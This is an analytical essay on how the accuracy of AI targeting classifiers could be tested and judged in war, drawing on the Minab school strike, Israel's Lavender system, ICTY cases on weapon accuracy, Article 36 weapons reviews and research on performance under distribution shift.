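On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, but in March Livingstone reported at least 168 dead. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation, and the building had been inside its perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

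The missiles appear to have gone where planners sent them. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was itself the target and rejected the idea that an attack on the installation had hit it by accident. Cummings had named the Tomahawk as a weapon that already met her standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. The school was a fixed target and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases listed it as a military site.

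The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times account of how that happened. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. American doctrine includes an optional step for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone took it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

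Officials at first described an ordinary human mistake, telling The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarises a preliminary assessment by U.S. Central Command, which ran the campaign. The assessment found that the command's intelligence maps did not show that the site had become a school, and that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

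By September the account was more complicated. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports what officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg. They blamed bad intelligence and outdated satellite imagery, but also too much trust in the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records, though it is not clear why. Palantir, which makes the platform, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

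The school was already mislabeled as a base in the database, and none of these accounts describes a classifier misidentifying it from an image. Minab is therefore evidence about wrong aim points and people's trust in software, but it doesn't show that image recognition failed. A classifier might even have helped if someone had given it a newer image, since a soccer pitch and playground markings were visible from above by 2018.

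The case does expose a problem with testing such software. If testers had scored Maven's recommendations against the official database in January 2026, they would have marked the school as a correct target, because the database contained the same mistake. Artillery tests don't depend on such a database, because testers can measure where a shell landed.

### When half the reports are wrong

A classifier can also cause the error, even when its data are up to date. Suppose the software in the officer's loitering munition reports 95% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones as military. As with the tanks and trucks, the share of wrong reports depends on what is in the area. If 50 of 1,000 vehicles are military, the software will on average make 47.5 correct reports and 47.5 wrong ones.

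| Share of vehicles that are military | Share of reports that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5% |
| 1 in 5 | 17% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% |

A developer could truthfully call the software 95% accurate in every row, even though the share of the munition's attacks that are on the wrong target rises with civilian traffic. A howitzer's scatter gives the officer a more stable guide. If more people move into the village, a stray shell will do more harm, but the share of shells that go astray stays the same.

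How much a second check helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a second classifier has the same error rates and its errors are independent. If the munition attacks only when both agree, about 45 correct reports and 2.4 wrong ones remain, so about 5% are wrong. But if developers trained both classifiers on the same pictures, the second may make many of the same mistakes. A person who checks the report may do no better with the same blurred image, especially after the software has labelled it a tank.

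### Twenty munitions

The shared flaws that Scharre warned about matter most when a commander uses many munitions at once. Suppose a mission involves 20 munitions, each with a 2% chance of attacking the wrong object. The average is 0.4 wrong attacks per mission in every row below.

| How the errors arise | Missions with no error | Missions with five or more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 67% | 0.004% |
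| Partly shared: in 4% of missions, something about the setting gives each munition an even chance of error | 96% | 4% |
| Fully shared: in 2% of missions, all 20 munitions make the error | 98% | 2% |

The last row could arise if the software always mistakes a certain type of farm trailer for a rocket launcher. The middle row is probably the most realistic. Large failures are about 1,000 times as common in the middle row as in the first, but a test that reported only the 2% rate would not distinguish between the two rows.

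Conventional weapons can also share an error. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles struck the compound at Minab in rapid succession. One wrong database entry could account for all three strikes. But missiles aimed at one set of coordinates endanger people in one place, while 20 munitions that search for targets separately could attack 20 trailers on 20 farms.

Shared errors can also stay hidden for longer. With independent errors, there is a 98% chance that at least one munition has attacked the wrong object by the end of the tenth mission, so users have probably had a chance to notice the problem. With fully shared errors, there is an 82% chance that all ten missions were completed without a mistake, and the commander may have come to trust the software completely. Launching the munitions one at a time and stopping after the first mistake would limit the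 damage, but only if someone discovered the mistake before the next launch.

### Lavender

The best-known accuracy figure for software that picks targets concerns people rather than vehicles. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that the Israeli army had used a machine-learning system called Lavender in Gaza to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. He cited six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender scored people from 1 to 100, and early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000.

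According to the officers, about two weeks into the war staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and judged that 90% of them belonged to Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Another said the army treated mistakes statistically, so nobody had to be sure about any one person as long as the system was right often enough, which is much like how gunners reason about duds.

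The 90% figure was in one respect more useful than a detection rate. It was the share of marked people who were correctly marked, so it already reflected how rare militants were in the population. The sample was not badly small either, since 300 people would give a standard error of less than 2 percentage points. Even so, a 10% error rate across 37,000 marked people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked.

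The figure left out much of what a commander would need to know. The staff checked Lavender's output against other intelligence, which could itself be wrong. They also checked for affiliation with Hamas, and a person can have ties to Hamas without being a lawful target. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. The number of people marked depended on the army's threshold, and a lower threshold would probably produce more mistakes than the sample had found.

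The 90% figure also didn't cover the strike that followed. The army often bombed marked men's homes at night, and one officer said the man was sometimes not there. If, hypothetically, the man was home in 80% of strikes, a correctly marked man would be there in only 72% of them. The figure didn't count civilian deaths either. Two of the officers said that in the early weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant.

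The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. No independent check of the 90% figure seems to be public. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that in May a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths in total by then. The Israeli military disputed the figures. The figures cover the whole war, including many deaths unrelated to Lavender, so they can't show how often Lavender was right.

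### The dispute over the law

Three rules in the law of armed conflict bear on these errors. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets and minimize civilian harm. An attack on a military target can be lawful even when the attacker knows that civilians nearby will die. The dispute is whether the expected victims of misidentification count as nearby civilians in this sense.

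Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that misidentifying a target is the same kind of error as missing it. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians usually inside and an office building next door. The attacker can use a guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the command centre, or a small armed drone that recognises combat dress and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five of the civilians. Wood supposes that the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths, so using either weapon would be proportionate. The duty to minimise harm then normally requires the attacker to choose the drone.

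Critics would object that the two deaths differ because the bomb kills a cleaner who happens to be near a military target, while the drone selects the cleaner and shoots. Wood replies by asking who broke the rule, and when. At launch, the attacker directed the drone at the command centre, a military target. A bomb is even less able than the drone to tell a cleaner from a soldier. Wood says that no one is making a new attack when the drone later fires at the cleaner, because in law an attack is an act of violence and software can't act. It carries out a process that the attacker started, as a shell does in flight.

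Some scholars would go further than these critics and say that even the bomb breaches distinction, since the attacker knows it must kill the civilians inside. Wood says the International Criminal Court would agree, but rejects this view because it would reward an army for hiding behind hostages.

Wood's example is persuasive partly because the drone stays in one building, where everyone it might shoot by mistake would have died in the bombing anyway. The officer's loitering munition, by contrast, might attack a tractor 2 kilometres from the mortar, and the howitzer would not have endangered the tractor's driver. Restricting the munition to the mortar's immediate surroundings would bring it closer to Wood's case, and he agrees that a weapon without limits on area and time could be a grave risk. Over a wide area, though, the munition endangers people the howitzer would not have, and it isn't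 obvious that the commander may count them in the same way.

Wood's method also requires an estimate of how many mistaken attacks to expect. He says commanders must understand a weapon well enough to judge its risks, and that a less predictable weapon will have fewer lawful uses. But a classifier's accuracy can fall sharply in new conditions, so the commander may not know whether to expect four mistaken attacks or forty. Even a correct average may be a poor guide, because an average of 0.4 mistakes per mission could mean one mistake in some missions or 20 in a rare one.

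The rules apply differently when nobody forecasts the mistake, as at Minab. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) doubts that the attack breached distinction, assuming that planners honestly believed the building was part of the Revolutionary Guard compound. It says proportionality does not apply when an attack rests on a mistake, because there was no expected civilian harm to weigh, but it considers a breach of the duty of precaution almost certain. Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) disagrees about distinction. It says the strike appears to have broken the rules against making civilians and civilian objects the object of attack, but would be the war crime of attacking them only if the attackers acted intentionally and with the required knowledge.

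On Boothby's reading, an honest misidentification can still be a failure of distinction. Wood's critics say something similar about the drone, but Boothby's reading doesn't settle their case, because Boothby was writing about a building that people chose as a target. Wood's attacker chooses a command centre and expects the drone to make some mistakes inside it.

The UN mission judged the Minab strike most harshly. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission called the attack reckless, meaning that the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and went ahead. American officials did not respond to its requests for information.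 President Trump had said in June that "nobody did that on purpose" and that mistakes are made.

The finding of recklessness matters for test figures because an army can't call a mistake a surprise if trials showed that its munition attacks the wrong vehicle 2% of the time. Wood would have the commander weigh the 2% in advance and go ahead if the expected harm is acceptable. A critic could cite the same 2% as proof that the commander knew the weapon would select civilians as targets.

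### Who checks afterwards

An artillery observer can see a miss, but a misidentification can look like a success because the munition hit what it was aimed at. Its camera may have sent back a last picture, but that is the picture the software misclassified. Another drone can film the wreck, though it may be too badly burned to identify. Misidentified people are even harder to detect, because a body in civilian clothes doesn't show whether the person was a fighter.

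Armies assess damage after strikes, but often they check only whether the target was destroyed. One intelligence source told +972 that the Israeli army followed up properly only on senior Hamas commanders. In other cases, the source said, the air force reported whether the building had blown up, and the staff moved on to the next target. According to Klare, Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Judged only by a report that the building had collapsed, the strike at Minab would have counted as a success until someone found out what the building was.

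If people discover only some of the mistakes, the combat record will make the software look more accurate than it is. Suppose a munition makes 100 attacks, 20 of them on civilian trucks, and people discover only five of those mistakes. The record will show a 5% error rate instead of 20%. Unlike a record of where shells landed, this record could also make the classifier worse, because developers who retrain it on the record will add the other 15 civilian trucks to its pictures of military vehicles.

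According to Torpey, some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the mistake at Minab that the United States had hit the school. Outsiders could also investigate the strike. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) cites an analysis in which the investigative group Bellingcat used video and satellite images to identify the missile as a Tomahawk.

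Official correction has been slower. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying a CNN report. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released its findings. After the strike, which killed more than 100 children, the error led Palantir to add a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some.

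Few people had the job of looking for such errors. Torpey reports that the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% in recent years, and Central Command's from ten people to one. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the U.S. government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than in whether a person or a machine decides. Without such checks, he said, an army can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse.

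Lewis was talking about an army with satellites and investigators, after a strike on a school that had its own website. If the officer's munition hits a farmer's tractor behind enemy lines, only the farmer's family and neighbours will know it was a tractor, and they have no way to tell the battery.

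## What courts and weapons reviewers have asked commanders to know about accuracy

In May 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb from about 50 kilometres away, the limit of the weapon's range. At that distance an Orkan can miss by about 1,000 metres in any direction. Milan Martić had ordered the attack, and judges relied on this figure when they convicted him of attacking civilians. They did not ask whether he understood why the rocket was so inaccurate.

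Judges look at accuracy after an attack, while weapons reviewers look at it before a weapon enters service and can tell commanders in which conditions not to use the weapon.

### Rockets at the end of their range

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted Martić in 2007. He had been president of the self-declared Serb republic in Croatia and had ordered the rocket attacks on Zagreb after a Croatian offensive. The rockets killed seven people and injured 214 over two days.

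The judges heard evidence about the Orkan, mainly from an artillery expert, Lieutenant Colonel Poje. The Orkan is an unguided rocket that opens 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground and scatters 288 bomblets over about two hectares. Each bomblet throws out 420 pellets. The rocket's error grows with range, and Poje said the area of dispersion for a launch from 49 kilometres was an ellipse of 972 by 1,032 metres.

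The defence argued that Zagreb contained military targets, including the Ministry of Defence, the presidential palace and the airport. The rockets hit only one of the targets that the Serb army reported firing at, the airport, where one bomblet landed in a parking lot. The judges considered the presence of military targets irrelevant, because a rocket with these characteristics, fired from this distance, could not hit a specific target.

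They did not specify what share of rockets should land within 1,000 metres, so their figure is neither a probable error nor a CEP. A more exact figure would probably not have helped Martić. The ministry's complex measured 300 by 400 metres. Even if Poje's ellipse was only about a kilometre across, the complex would fill about 15% of it, and most of the rest would be city.

A senior officer of the Serb army testified that anyone familiar with such weapons knew they were meant for wide areas rather than points. Poje thought the consequences were easy to work out, though he allowed that some people might not know them. The judges found that those involved knew the effects before the first attack. They thought there could be no doubt of this by the second day, after extensive news coverage of the first.

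The evidence against Martić included his own statements as well as the rocket's scatter. In October 1994 he had threatened to shell Zagreb, and after the attacks he spoke to a United Nations envoy of further rocket attacks that would leave 100,000 people dead. In *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2008), the appeals judges upheld his conviction for the shelling.

### Bombs that nobody could aim

General Dragomir Milošević commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo. His soldiers attached rockets to aircraft bombs weighing about 100 or 250 kilograms and launched them from trucks. In a second judgment from 2007, the ICTY convicted him of crimes that included terrorising civilians.

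The evidence about accuracy was rougher than in Martić's case. Thomas Knustad, a Norwegian military observer, estimated that a modified bomb could land as much as a kilometre from its target. Even the larger bomb had a range of less than 8 kilometres, so a one-kilometre miss would be at least 13% of the range, compared with about 2% for the Orkan. Berko Zečević, a prosecution expert, said the bombs strayed further because soldiers mounted the rockets crudely.

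The defence did little to dispute this. One of its witnesses, Major Veljović, called the bombs "completely inaccurate". Its expert, General Garović, contested Zečević's technical evidence, but said that if it was right, nobody could guess what such a bomb would hit.

According to *Sarajevo Siege General Gets 33 Years*, a report by the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR), the judges found that the corps knew well how inaccurate the bombs were. They also cited an order of 6 April 1995 in which Milošević told a brigade to choose the target where a bomb would cause "the greatest casualties and material damage". IWPR later reported that the appeals judges reduced Milošević's sentence but confirmed his guilt for ordering the shelling with these bombs.

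The lack of a precise accuracy figure did not protect Milošević. If a commander knows that nobody can predict where a weapon will land, a court can count that as knowledge of the weapon's effects. The judges used evidence about the bombs' design to establish what the bombs did. Their finding about what Milošević knew did not depend on whether he had understood the rocket mountings.

### The 200-metre margin

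In the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, judges treated his artillery as accurate enough that shells landing far from any military target were probably meant to land there. This was the opposite of their reasoning about the Orkan and the modified bombs, which they treated as too inaccurate to aim at a military target in a city.

Gotovina's forces shelled four towns, including Knin, in August 1995, during an offensive to retake territory from the Croatian Serbs. The trial judges assumed the gunners had aimed at a military target if a shell landed within 200 metres of one, but many shells landed 300 to 700 metres away. SENSE Center's *Shelling Was Indiscriminate* reports that the judges concluded the army had shelled the towns to make Serb civilians flee. In 2011 they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and another general, Mladen Markač, to 18.

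The appeals judges overturned the convictions in *The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač* (2012). All five agreed that the trial judges had been wrong to adopt the 200-metre margin, because they had not linked it to any evidence. Experts had explained that wind, air temperature and muzzle velocity affect where a shell lands, but the trial judges had no detailed evidence about these factors on the day. They had also applied the same margin to all four towns, although the guns had fired from different distances. Three of the five appeals judges thought the evidence could not support the convictions without the margin, and the other two dissented.

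Lebegern's figures for a 155 mm howitzer show why a single margin is a problem. They cover both the scatter of the shells and the error in the centre of the pattern when an observer corrects the fire. If the errors follow a bell curve, the share of shells aimed at a target that would land more than 200 metres short of or beyond it is as follows.

| Range (metres) | Combined probable error (metres) | Shells more than 200 metres short or over |
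|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 44 | 0.2% |
| 6,000 | 51 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 59 | 2.2% |
| 14,000 | 71 | 5.7% |

At a range of 2,000 metres, a shell landing that far from the target would be good evidence that the crew had aimed elsewhere or made a serious mistake. At 14,000 metres, about one shell in 17 would land that far away. These figures show that the margin should have depended on the weapon, the range and whether anyone was correcting the fire. The right margin for the Croatian army can't be calculated from them, because it used different weapons.

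### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires states to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) reports that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out such reviews. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

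Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, says reviewers must be able to understand a weapon's test results, computer models, ballistics data, specifications and likely effects. For AI, they must also understand how developers trained the system. Reviewers don't have to be engineers, but they need a good grasp of the weapon and often have to work with engineers. A state that buys a weapon can't rely on the manufacturer's assurances or on another state's review.

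Backstrom and Henderson (2013), in *New capabilities in warfare*, explain that engineers need to know which legal rules will apply to a weapon, and that lawyers need to know how troops will use it so that they can write guidelines that allow for its technical weaknesses. Secrecy makes it harder to share this information, because armed forces often split the details of a weapon among people who are not cleared to see each other's work.

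Backstrom and Henderson give the example of the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which the Pentagon never fielded. Its software could ignore a T-72 tank as a low-priority target and keep searching for a mobile missile launcher. They presume that such high-priority targets are clearly military, which would make them easier for software to recognise. But if the enemy used ambulances as mobile command posts, the software would still have difficulty identifying which ambulances were military targets.

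### From test results to instructions

A review can end with approval, a ban or approval with conditions. For artillery, a reviewer might recommend that crews not fire at targets close to civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk. Under Australia's guide, reviewers can find a weapon generally lawful but attach considerations for its use. Armed forces can then write these into their rules of engagement or operating procedures.

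Buchan applies this to an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun. Suppose tests show that it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in the first set of conditions.

Each line of such a checklist needs enough trials to support it. Suppose testers show the vehicle 200 civilians in good weather and 20 in fog, and it makes no mistakes in either. At 95% confidence, its true error rate could be as high as 1.5% in good weather and 14% in fog. A reviewer who saw only the combined result of no errors in 220 trials might approve it for both conditions.

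Buchan doubts that good results are enough for opaque software. Without a sound technical explanation, he writes, a system's success in telling civilians from combatants may be "more luck than judgement". He wants technical experts to satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If the experts can't, reviewers may have to restrict the system to defence or to stable environments, or require direct human control throughout. If such limits aren't possible or aren't enough, reviewers may have to reject the system.

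Yet Buchan's checklist doesn't depend on an explanation. Commanders can be told to keep the vehicle out of the rain even if nobody knows why it does badly in bad weather. An explanation would be more useful for conditions the testers left out, such as smoke, because it might show whether the vehicle would perform as it does in bad weather or in good.

Buchan thinks a weapon needs a new review only after a material change, and he counts making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel as a minor one. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Retraining a classifier leaves the hardware and the purpose the same, but it can change which objects the software gets wrong. When staff had Maven's algorithms retrained overnight for Ukraine, they changed what a reviewer would have tested. A commander's checklist based on the earlier version might no longer apply.

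### Could a misidentification rate be used in the same way?

Suppose a review finds that the officer's loitering munition mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for military vehicles on dry farmland and 20% in snow, and its checklist prohibits use in snow. A commander who reads this and then launches the munition over a snow-covered village is in much the same position as one who orders rocket fire at a city from extreme range. Both have chosen conditions that make a known error large. A prosecutor could use the checklist as evidence of what the commander knew, without showing that the commander understood neural networks.

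A rate would also affect whether the commander had good reason to believe a particular report. Backstrom and Henderson quote the ICTY's 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded the corps around Sarajevo. Under that judgment, nobody may attack an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house, unless it is reasonable to believe, on the information available to them, that the enemy is using it for military action. This standard contains no percentage. A classifier's reports are wrong more often where military vehicles are rare, so with the same test figures, a commander could reasonably act on a report where half the vehicles are military but not where only one in 100 is.

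This is also why a court or ministry should not adopt a general rule that, say, 95% accuracy is good enough. Such a rule would repeat the mistake of the 200-metre margin by ignoring the conditions that determine how many wrong attacks to expect.

A commander's knowledge is harder to establish when nobody has tested the munition in snow. The Sarajevo judgment suggests that the lack of a figure is no excuse, but in that case everyone involved could see that the modified bombs were inaccurate. Users of a classifier that has worked well all summer would have no such sign that it might fail in snow. A court would probably need evidence that someone had told the commander about the risk, such as through a checklist listing snow as untested.

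Even then, the error rate alone might not prove much. Martić had threatened the city he shelled, and Milošević had asked for the greatest casualties. Neither case shows that judges would convict a commander who had no such intentions but accepted a high error rate.

Investigators can rerun a classifier on the same image if the army has kept the image and that version of the software, whereas they can't fire the same shell again in the same wind. If the software calls the truck a tank again, this could establish that it made the mistake. To show whether the commander should have expected the mistake, investigators would still need the error rates for those conditions.

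States usually keep their weapons reviews secret, so a court may never see those rates. Prosecutors would then struggle to prove that the commander knew the risk, and a commander who had followed the checklist might not be able to produce it in court.

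## Could a classifier have the equivalent of a firing table?

Testers could turn a reviewer's checklist into something close to a firing table by adding the classifier's error rate for each set of conditions. They could measure many of these rates. But no method yet reliably predicts a classifier's accuracy in conditions for which testers have no labelled pictures, and an army at war is likely to meet such conditions.

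### A table for the loitering munition

Suppose testers flew the officer's loitering munition with one version of its software and one daylight camera, at a range of 1 kilometre. The results below are invented, and 95% confidence intervals are in parentheses.

| Camera angle, weather and ground | Missed targets | False alarms | Wrong reports if 1 vehicle in 20 is military | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
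| 30° down, clear, farmland | 5% (3–8%) | 1% (0.6–1.5%) | 17% | May use |
| 60° down, clear, farmland | 20% (15–26%) | 4% (3–6%) | 49% | Operator confirms each attack |
| 30° down, snow, farmland | 30% (18–45%) | 10% (5–20%) | 73% | Do not use |
| 30° down, fog, farmland | No trials | No trials | Unknown | Do not use |

The share of wrong reports comes from a formula. If s is the share of vehicles that are military, d the share of those that the software finds, and f its false alarm rate, then

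share of reports that are wrong = f(1 − s) / [f(1 − s) + ds]

No trial can supply s, so intelligence staff would have to estimate it for the area and the hour, much as weather staff give gunners the wind data.

The intervals for snow are wide because the testers filmed only 40 military and 60 civilian vehicles in it. In snow, 54% of the reports would be wrong if both error rates were at the favourable end of their intervals, and 87% would be wrong if both were at the unfavourable end.

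### Which rows trials could fill

Range and camera angle are the easiest conditions to cover, because testers can measure them and choose them in advance. Testers may also be able to estimate accuracy between the values they tested. In Shaya's radar tests, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the viewing angle moved away from those used in training, so a correction for angle seems possible, at least for one network.

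Testing in different weather is harder because testers have to wait for it. They may also have few pictures of the enemy's newest vehicles, and the enemy can choose its camouflage after the table is finished.

Snow and farmland are also descriptions rather than measurements. Weather staff can combine the winds at many heights into one steady wind because they can calculate from the equations how much each layer moves the shell. No one can reduce snow to a single figure in this way, because snow on a roof, slush on a road and flakes in front of the camera each change the picture differently, and how much each matters depends on what the network learned in training.

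A change of location can cause a similar problem. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. They want developers to test such systems in different operating conditions and tell users where each does well or badly, roughly as the table above does. They also want extra scrutiny of predictive software, except where its predictions rest on well-understood physical laws and directly relevant data, such as predictions of where a ballistic missile will land.

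Some conditions would never get a row because nobody would think of them. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers progressively strengthened the link between colour and vehicle type in a set of bus and truck pictures. Accuracy on trucks fell by 21% on unbiased pictures but rose by 4.2% in tests with the same bias, so testers who had only the biased pictures would have recorded an improvement.

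The number of rows grows quickly too. Three ranges, four angles, four kinds of weather, five kinds of ground and two levels of light make 480 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1% in each, testers would need at least 299 different civilian vehicles per row and no false alarms, or about 143,500 pictures in all. Unlike shells, pictures can be reused, so developers can test the next version of the software on the same set, although if they do this often they may end up tuning the software to those pictures.

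### Predicting the missing rows

Developers could calculate the missing rows if accuracy in familiar conditions predicted accuracy in new ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that it often does. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy in familiar conditions against its accuracy in new ones. For many kinds of change, the points fell close to a straight line. In one test, they trained models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tried them on images from 2016 to 2018, scoring each model by its accuracy in the region where it did worst. A line explained 98% of the variation among 162 models.

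The line appears once each accuracy is converted into a position on a bell curve. An accuracy of 95% becomes 1.64, because 95% of the curve lies below 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the line for snow were

snow = 0.8 × clear − 0.6

A classifier that is right 95% of the time in clear weather would then score 0.8 × 1.64 − 0.6 = 0.71 in snow, which converts back to 76%. This calculation is much like looking up a correction in a firing table.

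But developers need labelled pictures from the snow to draw the line, and they could use those pictures to test the classifier directly. Some changes also produce no line. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. Networks that were right 95% of the time on slides from these hospitals were right anywhere from about 50% to 95% of the time on slides from a new hospital, and 50% is no better than guessing.

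A later method doesn't need labels. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) explains that when accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree tends to follow the same line. An army could film a snowy region, run several classifiers on the pictures and use their agreement to estimate accuracy, without knowing what any picture showed. But this depends on accuracy following a line, which the army couldn't confirm without labels. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship, so that the classifier that did best in trials would tend to do worst in the field.

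Another approach predicts accuracy on new pictures from the classifier's confidence scores. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of familiar pictures. Developers find the score that 90% of those pictures exceed, then count how many new pictures exceed it. If 70% do, they predict an accuracy of 70%. The prediction fails if the classifier is confidently wrong, as the Air Force's experimental program was when it was used with a new sensor.

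In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten prediction methods on 1,444 models and 29 sets of test data. They scored each method on how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking by true accuracy in the new conditions. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means a ranking no better than chance, and a negative score means the ranking tended to run backwards.

| What changed | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models |
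|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruption of small photographs | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Wildlife photographs from new camera sites | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Wildlife photographs from new sites, another dataset | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |

Yu and colleagues counted a method as effective if it scored above 0.7. None of the ten methods did on either set of wildlife photographs, where angle, light and background change together, as they would for the munition. The satellite result is more encouraging for an army that searches overhead images.

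The methods did especially badly when models had learned a misleading shortcut from their training data. In one dataset most of the blond people were women, and models trained on it confidently labeled blond men as not blond. If a classifier had learned in the same way that anything with a long tube is a gun, it would label the farmer's tractor and irrigation pipe a gun with high confidence, and its confidence score would not reveal the mistake.

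A commander also needs to know a classifier's accuracy, not just how it ranks against others. *ALSA* (2025) measured the errors of seven accuracy estimators. On new photographs collected to resemble an old test set, their average errors ranged from 1.2 to 5.7 percentage points. Errors of that size may be acceptable when choosing between two classifiers, but they would be far too large when estimating false alarms, because a rate of 6% instead of 1% means six times as many civilian vehicles reported as military.

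Work from 2026 has not removed the basic obstacle. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a common method that gives more weight to test pictures that resemble current conditions. If half of the new pictures show snow, the snow results count for half of the estimate. The method assumes that pictures that look the same still show the same kind of object, which is false if an enemy disguises rocket launchers as farm trucks. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), existing estimators rely entirely on the model they evaluate, so its biases distort the estimate. The paper adds a second, more general model as a guide. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that useful guarantees require some constraint on how the old and new conditions are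 related. A standard measure of that relationship cannot generally be estimated without labels from the new conditions.

### A warning outside the operating envelope

A gunner can read a thermometer to check whether the propellant is within the table's range. To make the equivalent check, the munition would need an alarm that detects unfamiliar images. American policy has long assumed a similar safeguard. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which called for rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic testing. If a weapon could not complete an attack as its operator intended, it was to ask the operator or stop, but a confidently wrong classifier would not trigger either response.

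Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues tested such an alarm on radar images of military vehicles in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025). The team, which included U.S. Navy and Air Force researchers, trained networks on simulated images with heavy added noise. The alarm compared the network's internal representation of each new image with those of familiar images. It flagged a new image if the distance to its nearest match was greater than the same distance for about 99% of the familiar images.

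The alarm was a poor guide to whether the network would be right. For one network, it flagged 66% of the simulated images without added noise, yet the network named 98% of them correctly. On real images from a steeper angle, the alarm flagged 88% and the network was right only 26% of the time. A second network was right 81% of the time on the same real images, but its alarm flagged 96% of them, so a commander who relied on the alarm would have rejected the more accurate network.

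The alarm was of some use in predicting whether the first network was right. On real images from familiar angles, the network was right on 76% of the images the alarm passed and 52% of those it flagged. About a quarter of the network's answers on the passed images were still wrong.

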